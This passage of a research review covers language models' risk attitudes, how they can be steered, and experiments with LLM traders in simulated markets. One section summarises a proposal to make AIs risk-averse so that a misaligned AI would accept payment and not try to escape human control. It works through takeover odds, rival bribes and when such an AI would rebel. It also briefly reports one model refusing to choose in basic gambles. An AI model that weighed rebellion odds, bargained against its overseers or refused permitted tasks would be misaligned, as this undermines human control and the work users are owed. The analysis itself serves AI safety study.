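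Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The pattern among the five is probably real for these models, even though leaving out an exception after seeing the results usually makes a finding look stronger than it is. If the rankings were random, the chance that any five of the six would keep the same order across all three tasks would be below 1 in 2,000. The drone ratings are a weaker measure of perceived danger because participants gave them after the flight.

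A model can keep its place in such a ranking even when its own choices shift a good deal, which explains part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues asked whether a model that takes more risks than others continues to do so, whereas Buchanan and Foster asked whether a model treats risk the same way each time. The studies also tested different models. Buchanan and Foster's were mostly small or fairly old, and had to answer with a single letter.

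Mikaelson and colleagues found that three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, hardly changed their answers across dozens of rewordings. Opus 5 was less steady. Its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures show the opposite.)

Their explanation is that most newer models work out the average payoff of each option and choose the larger one, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Older models usually worked out the average too, but more often went with the story instead. Among replies with the higher-average choice, the share that made no use of the story rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. This is a kind of consistency, but it may reveal little about how a model acts when it isn't given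 the odds, as in the drone task. The benchmark also used only even odds, so it does not cover small chances of disaster.

Opus 5's choices depended more on the circumstances. In one scenario, an AI could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, and its stated reason was that it did not value independence for its own sake. Gemini and GPT-5.6 calculated the average and gambled, even when the guaranteed option was 34.

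Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. It refused to choose in all the basic gambles over its own tokens. It also refused the question about independent decisions 89 percent of the time when the gamble was listed first, but only 1 percent of the time when the sure option was. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore left Opus 5.5 out of their comparisons.

### Setting the attitude by prompt or by training

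Telling a model to be bold or cautious shifts its risk-taking in the intended direction, but only roughly. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question test from personal finance, on which higher scores mean more risk-taking. One version of Qwen 2.5 scored 23 with a plain prompt, 45 with an aggressive prompt and 16 with a cautious one.

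A high score does not necessarily mean a love of risk. One question is a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 and a 5 percent chance of $100,000. The last option earns the most points, but it also has the highest average payoff, so a risk-neutral person would choose it.

Prompts were much worse than further training at producing a precise risk attitude. Wang and colleagues put up to 40 sample choices in the prompt and asked the models to follow the same pattern, but more examples brought no improvement. For the further training, they generated choices from a target utility function and trained the models to prefer them. With the better of two training methods, the models matched the target in 85 to 98 percent of new choices. A perfect copy would have scored between 94 and nearly 100 percent, because the target's choices were partly random.

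Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two values of b, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new portfolios, the trained models' values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. In the calmer portfolio example, both models would switch within a tenth of a percentage point of the intended return. The bias towards one position nearly disappeared. Each training run took at most two and a half hours.

Models can be trained to have a wide range of risk attitudes. One of Wang and colleagues' training targets was strongly risk-seeking, and the models learned it at least as well as the others. So someone could probably build the risk-seeking agents that Mohammadi and colleagues' coordination model requires, even if such people are rare. But training on financial lotteries changed the models' answers about money much more than their answers about health, ethics and recreation, so a trading agent trained to be risk-seeking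 may not be risk-seeking in general.

### One setting, many copies

A language model's default risk tolerance may affect millions of people at once, whereas a human adviser's affects a few clients. Buchanan and Foster point out that at that scale, the model's default starts to shape how a whole market allocates resources.

Suppose an asset pays 20 or nothing at even odds, and each person can buy one unit or none. If people's certainty equivalents are spread evenly from 7 to 12, a price rise from 9 to 10 cuts the share who buy from 60 to 40 percent. If everyone is instead a copy of a model that stops buying above 9.5, the share falls from 100 percent to zero. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most leading models switch this sharply, while Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek sometimes switched gradually.

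The sudden drop depends on buyers having to choose all or nothing. If they can vary the amount they buy, they adjust smoothly even when they are identical, as the investors in the ten-share market did. In any market, though, identical agents can't gain by passing risk to someone who minds it less.

Copies of an agent can also all fail together. Suppose a million people each use a copy of an agent that accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out its user's savings. If the gambles are independent, about 100 people will lose everything. If all the copies bet on the same event, most likely nobody will, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all million will. The average loss is the same in both cases, but an insurer could cover 100 ruined customers much more easily than a million.

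People may also differ more in their risk tolerance than models do. Sun and colleagues found that their 100 participants ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models clustered in a narrow band. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sample of six will usually span a narrower range than a sample of 100. But if a few models advise everyone, their default advice will reflect only a few risk attitudes.

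Agents could preserve human variety by copying the risk attitude of whoever they act for. Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán considered this in a 2024 report, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. Mikaelson and colleagues draw on it to argue that an agent serves its user best by taking the risks that suit the user's goals, and serves the user poorly by being too bold or too cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that an agent matched to a reckless user may endanger other people, and that nobody may be clearly responsible for the harm. This is a good reason to limit how closely an agent matches its user's risk attitude.

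Matching is also difficult in practice. People's answers to questions about risk are so noisy that an agent that asked its user only once could easily misjudge her risk tolerance.

### The case for risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) starts from a different worry, which is that a future AI might acquire goals its developers never intended and try to escape human control. In it, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over their own resources, and then paying them to cooperate. Their example uses the utility function

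u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so a 50 percent chance of unlimited wealth, with nothing otherwise, is worth at most 0.5. A 51 percent chance of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or just over 0.5, so the AI prefers it. It would even give up the chance of unlimited wealth for $70 in cash.

A risk-neutral AI with a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe's resources would want more than half of them as a bribe. The CARA AI would settle for $394 even if it thought humans had only a 51 percent chance of keeping their word. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is about 10 cents a day. Developers could pay far more than this to leave a margin for error, and could build up a record of paying.

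The right degree of risk aversion is fairly flexible. If α were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary offer would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks a very capable AI's work could justify. Too much risk aversion creates a different danger, because an AI with α above about 0.07 would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394.

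A risk-averse AI could still take risks with its employer's money. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take risks for the fund, and Forethought suggests doing the same with AIs. Such schemes need care, because option-like pay pushed prices well above fundamental value in Holmen and colleagues' experimental markets with student traders.

CARA also has two practical advantages over other kinds of risk aversion. A CARA agent's choices don't depend on what it already owns, so a trainer can tell which answer to reward without knowing the AI's wealth. An agent that dislikes a bet also dislikes any number of independent repetitions of it, so running for a long time or in many copies gives it no reason to start gambling.

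### Objections and rival AIs

Nobody can safely test whether caution learned on small gambles would hold when an AI has a real chance of taking over the world. Forethought accepts this and suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

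The benchmark results show how much training would have to change the model's risk attitudes to produce CARA. A CARA agent that gave up 5 percent for certainty in the $10 gamble would accept a guaranteed payment of barely more than $5 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Opus 5 required about $8.5 million. It becomes more cautious as the stakes grow, but far more slowly than a CARA agent would.

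Even a perfectly trained CARA agent would rebel if it were sure enough of winning. With a guaranteed salary worth $800 in total, the AI in the example would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97 percent, but a very powerful AI might believe its chance was that high. Forethought proposes making deals with earlier, weaker AIs, paying them to reveal their real goals and help make later AIs safe.

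One argument for the opposite policy is that a misaligned AI that likes risk might attempt a takeover early, when it would probably fail, and so give everyone a clear warning. A cautious one might turn down every deal and wait. But the early attempt might succeed, and people might dismiss a failed one as a malfunction. Deals can also produce useful safety research if AIs accept them.

Developers may struggle to judge that research, so an AI could be paid for work that only looks good. Forethought suggests audits, criticism by other AIs, and payment years later, once people can judge the result. A five-year delay would raise the $394 to about $633.

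Outsiders could also try to bribe a risk-averse AI. Forethought expects the AI to trust its developers more, and a bigger offer cannot make up for lower trust. If the AI sees a 51 percent chance of getting its developers' $394, and at most a 50 percent chance that an outsider will pay, the outsider cannot outbid the developers with any sum. But the developers could lose in the same way. If the AI trusted an outsider at 60 percent, the outsider would need to offer only $190, and the developers could not outbid that however much they offered.

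Forethought's list of potential problems includes such bidders, but not competition between AIs with different risk attitudes. With the risk premium and volatility that Calvet and colleagues assume, an AI with α = 0.01 would hold about $200 in shares whether it owned $1,000 or $1 million. Forethought counts this reluctance to invest as a safety benefit because it stops the AI from gradually becoming rich enough to take control. But if other developers released less risk-averse AIs that could also own property, those AIs would probably end up with most of the wealth.

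The cautious AI would be a weak bargainer too. It would get $218 if it split $1,000 with a risk-neutral AI under Nash's rule. An employer could pay it to invest boldly or bargain hard on the employer's behalf, but that would not protect the AI's own share.

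## Experimental markets with language-model traders

Tests with single gambles show how much risk a language model will accept, but not what happens when models trade with one another and each order changes the price the others see. Researchers have therefore run classic laboratory markets with language models in place of the students. Most of these experiments vary the model, its instructions or its information. Only one appears to give the traders different risk tolerances, and it never varies the mix of tolerances.

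### Bubbles in a share of known value

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) fill each market with 20 copies of one model. Every copy starts with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trades for 20 periods without borrowing or short-selling. Each period, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability and cash earns 5 percent. The experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. A share is therefore always worth 14, the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05, and the instructions include this value.

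Average prices still rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back. The table shows the typical gap between the price and 14 (the square root of the average squared gap) for seven of the 14 models. The last column covers markets in which 12 copies of the model traded with 12 copies of another model.

| Model | Alone | Mixed with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.7 | 10.0 |
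| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |

Some mixed markets did as badly as markets made up only of the more bubble-prone model. The ban on short-selling may help explain this. An agent that thinks the price is too high can sell its shares, but once they are gone it cannot push the price down any further, and more enthusiastic agents set the price, much as they do in Geanakoplos's example after the pessimists have sold.

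The bubbles seem to come from speculation more than from a taste for risk. When the price was above 14, the agents' written plans referred more often to following the trend and to reselling at a higher price. Ouyang and Sui then changed the instructions of every agent in the market. The average price was 16.96 with the ordinary instructions, 22.28 when the prompt encouraged agents to chase trends, and 15.44 when it discouraged them. (The paper's text describes these figures as changes in the agents' reasoning, but they appear to be average prices.)

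Ouyang and Sui came close to changing risk attitudes with a pair of prompts that altered how averse all the agents were to losses. When the agents were more averse to losses, the bubble disappeared and the average price fell to 14.09, almost exactly the share's value. Making them less averse gave an average price of 16.80, and the difference from the ordinary market could easily be due to chance. Since every agent received the same prompt, the result cannot show what a few bold agents would do among cautious ones.

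### One unusual agent among five

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, came closer to that question by changing a single participant. In their market, six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and a formula turns the forecasts into the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's fundamental value. If one agent raises its forecast by 60, the price rises by about 9.5. The agents earn money for accurate forecasts and never choose how much to invest, so risk tolerance has no direct role here.

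Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods. Of the 15 models they tested in groups of six copies, five produced bubbles, three stayed at or very near 60, and seven made biased forecasts without producing a bubble. More reasoning did not always help. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced bubbles in every run with its reasoning switched on and in none with it switched off.

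The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six produced bubbles on their own, yet 26 of the 50 runs had a bubble. In six of those runs, the market was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and turned volatile later. The price sometimes rose above about 660, which it could not have done if the two steadiest models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, had both kept forecasting 60. At least one of them must therefore have raised its forecasts.

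In another test, five copies of Qwen3-14B shared the market with one other agent. The table shows how the sixth agent changed the average bubble.

| Sixth agent | Periods from start to peak | Periods until the price halved |
|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Both newcomers began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend after finding that they could earn more. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, which slowed the bubble. Gemini tried to predict what the others would forecast, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. This strategy earned Gemini an average of 536 points a period, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the same position. The Qwen agents earned about 4 percent less alongside Gemini than alongside GPT-5 Mini.

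One participant in six can therefore change how sharply a market of language models rises and falls. But Saxena and colleagues changed much more than one trait when they swapped the models. Gemini was more capable than Qwen and also had more relevant knowledge, since its responses identified the experiment and sometimes included the price formula, which was not in its instructions.

### When agents share good or bad information

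Agents that react alike can also move a price together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate each agent's trading into a response to mispricing and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out in a large market. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent. The second term does not shrink however many agents there are. Ross and colleagues estimated it by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and had a floor of 0.010. By the formula, ten agents would bring it down to about 0.011, and a thousand more would hardly lower it further.

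Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. This evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and are not independent. Having the same developer made no clear difference. Kohli's simulated wealth managers likewise gained little from a wider choice of providers.

Ross and colleagues then ran markets of 100 rounds in which one of three language models traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90, and the language-model traders received a noisy signal of it. The price stayed closer to the true value when there were more language-model traders.

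The most aggressive traders made prices most accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite bought about 1.5 shares for each dollar of underpricing, and in markets without random traders the price was off by 1.3 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 bought about 1.15 shares per dollar, and the price was off by 2.1. In the ten-share market described earlier, a more risk-tolerant investor also trades more for each dollar of mispricing, so this is weak evidence that bold agents with good information could improve prices. Three models would line up in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and a model may trade heavily for reasons other than risk tolerance.

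The benefit reversed in another set of markets, where every agent read eight comments each round falsely claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25 to 30 percent. When language models did all the trading, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as when all trading was random. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral. However, the false comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow instructions.

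Prices also became more volatile as the share of language-model traders grew, even when comments were neutral and prices stayed fairly accurate. As in Dávila and Parlatore's theory, volatility alone is a poor measure of how well a market works.

### A market with assigned risk tolerance

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) told five copies of GPT-5.2 that they had high risk tolerance and another five that they had medium risk tolerance. The ten copies traded contracts on an uncertain event for ten rounds. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Each copy started with $10,000 and saw 200 random draws, each with the same chance of success as the event. That chance was either 5 or 95 percent.

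The experiments mainly tested whether traders avoid bets that tie up their money for a long time. The event they bet on was either four days or two years away, and the agents could put spare cash in a safe asset or a stock-like one. Some markets also paid interest on the contracts. Each row of the table covers 100 sessions.

| Time to the event | Interest on contracts | Share of wealth in contracts | Average error of the final price |
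|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 75% | 2.0 points |
| 4 days | Yes | 74% | 2.0 points |
| 2 years | No | 17% | 2.8 points |
| 2 years | Yes | 62% | 2.1 points |

High-tolerance agents put more than 80 percent of their wealth into contracts in three of the four kinds of market, while medium-tolerance agents levelled off at around 65 percent. In the fourth kind, two-year markets without interest, high-tolerance agents stayed below 50 percent and medium-tolerance agents below 20 percent. The labels clearly affected behaviour, and high-tolerance agents accounted for a larger share of the money at stake when a long wait discouraged the others.

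Maresca had also tried low-tolerance agents in pilot runs, but dropped them because they rarely traded. The paper's theoretical appendix uses a formula that shows what their absence does to the price. Without the cost of waiting, the number of contracts that a trader wants is

(wealth / risk aversion) × (log-odds of her belief − log-odds of the price)

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Purchases of Yes and No contracts must match, so the log-odds of the price are an average of the traders' log-odds, with more weight on traders who are richer or more risk-tolerant. Suppose two equally rich traders put the chance at 10 and 5 percent. If they are equally risk-tolerant, the price is 7.1 cents. If the first is three times as risk-tolerant, it is 8.4 cents.

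An agent that never trades has no effect on the price, so the price doesn't reflect anything the agent learned from its 200 draws. If real traders behaved like this, prices would mainly reflect the beliefs of the bolder ones. Similarly, Fellner and Maciejovsky found that their more risk-averse human participants traded less.

This formula gives more weight to a bold trader's belief, but her boldness doesn't systematically raise or lower the price. Shares differ because somebody has to own them all, and a bolder investor accepts a smaller reward for holding them. So even if Maresca had varied the mix of traders, a prediction market would be a poor test of whether bold agents inflate share prices.

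The agents were also poor at pooling what they knew. An agent that reported the share of successes in its own 200 draws would have been off by about 1.2 percentage points on average. The final price was off by more than that in all four kinds of market. Errors grew as trading went on.

The risk-tolerance labels are also imprecise. The instructions describe medium tolerance in a few words about balancing risk and return, but they also tell the agent to maximise its final wealth, which a literal reader might take as a reason to ignore risk. At the end of the published transcript, an agent holds 56,257 Yes contracts priced at 6 cents each, about a third of its wealth, on an event with a true chance of 5 percent. If this is the same agent that appears earlier in the transcript, it had medium tolerance and estimated the chance at 6.4 percent, so its stake under the Kelly rule would have been about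 half a percent of its wealth.

That agent also held most of one side of its market. Each Yes contract has a matching No contract, and at the average level of investment for such markets there would be about 62,000 of each. The agent may therefore have bought around nine tenths of the Yes contracts, which made the price depend heavily on its choices, regardless of its label.

### Runs on a mutual fund

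Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, test whether AI investors panic. A fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can either take out $1 now or wait. To pay each dollar, the fund must sell assets worth 1 + λ dollars, so early leavers impose a cost on those who stay. If n investors leave, each of the others gets

(50 − n(1 + λ)) / (50 − n) × return

The return averages 2θ, where θ measures the state of the economy from 0 to 1. If θ is below 0.5, everyone should leave. If λ is 0.25 and θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76, there are two equilibria, because each investor does best by staying if the others stay and leaving if they all leave. Above 0.76, a risk-neutral investor should stay whatever the others do.

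Anand and colleagues gave these choices to Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, and, in separate runs, to two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. If the fund owned shares, which return exactly 2θ, the Q-learning algorithms left when θ was below about 0.56, below which leaving is the safer choice if each of the others is equally likely to stay or go. If the fund owned bonds, which return 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing, nearly all the algorithms left even at a θ of 0.8, and some left at close to 0.9.

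A lone algorithm that owned bonds also left too often, so the other investors were not the main cause. It probably stopped choosing the volatile option after a run of low payoffs, as Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms did. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth $1.60 on average to a lone investor. Each new payoff makes up a tenth of the algorithm's updated estimate, so five defaults in a row cut the estimate from $1.60 to $0.94, less than the $1 it gets for leaving. The chance that any given five tries all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but the algorithm encounters each level of θ thousands of times.

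The language models behaved much the same whether the fund held shares or bonds. When λ was 0.05, o3-mini left if θ was below about 0.51, which is close to the efficient choice. This was an easy test, because at that λ a panic is possible only when θ is between 0.50 and 0.54. When λ was 0.35, o3-mini switched from leaving to staying at a θ of around 0.60, though some copies left at values up to about 0.85. Both kinds of AI can therefore panic when early withdrawals are costly, but the Q-learning agents with bonds did so far more often.

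In this game, the danger is too little risk tolerance, and a few risk-seeking investors could protect the rest. In the bond fund with λ = 0.25 and θ = 0.7, if the other 29 active investors all leave, staying pays $1.31 with a probability of 70 percent and otherwise nothing, an average of $0.92. A risk-neutral investor would leave too, but a risk-seeking one with β = 0.6 on the entropic measure would stay. Once three of the 30 are certain to stay, staying is worth at least $1.02 on average to everyone else, so the risk-neutral investors have no reason to leave. Anand and colleagues did not test such a group, and they never put the two kinds of AI in the same fund.

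### How far this applies to real trading

Few firms seem to let language models trade freely. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The use of AI for financial advice is more widespread. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56 percent of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year.

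Breeden's main concern about AI trading is that agents may respond alike to the same trigger and amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. She raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading, and of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The experiments with shared misinformation give some support to her concern. They also suggest a difficulty for regulators, because the agents' similarity made prices more accurate when the information was good.

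The Bank is running its own tests. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Breeden told Parliament in a letter that the work would focus on herding during sell-offs. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, announced a joint simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) will observe language models acting as portfolio managers. Its aims include comparing the models with agents that follow fixed rules and identifying what makes the models' behaviour correlated. The aims do not mention differences in risk tolerance.

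Live trading offers little evidence so far. In October 2025 the company Nof1 described Alpha Arena, a contest in which six leading language models each traded $10,000 of real money under the same prompt. The contest can show which model made money over a few weeks, but the accounts are too small to show how such agents would move a large market. With one account per model, luck is hard to separate from skill.

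No study appears to have isolated the effect of a few very risk-tolerant AI agents while holding information and capability equal. Researchers could do this by filling a market with copies of one model, giving them all the same information, and training some of them to be risk-seeking, since training sets risk attitudes more precisely than prompts do. They could then raise the number of risk-seeking copies from none to one, three and ten. In a second set of markets, they could make the other copies more cautious to keep the average risk tolerance fixed, which would separate the effect of differences in risk tolerance from the effect of a higher average.

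The market would need a share in fixed supply and loans against collateral. Neither Ouyang and Sui's agents nor Maresca's could borrow, so no lender could force them to sell after a loss. Comparing the moderate copies' earnings with their earnings in a market without bold copies would show whether the bold copies had cost them money.
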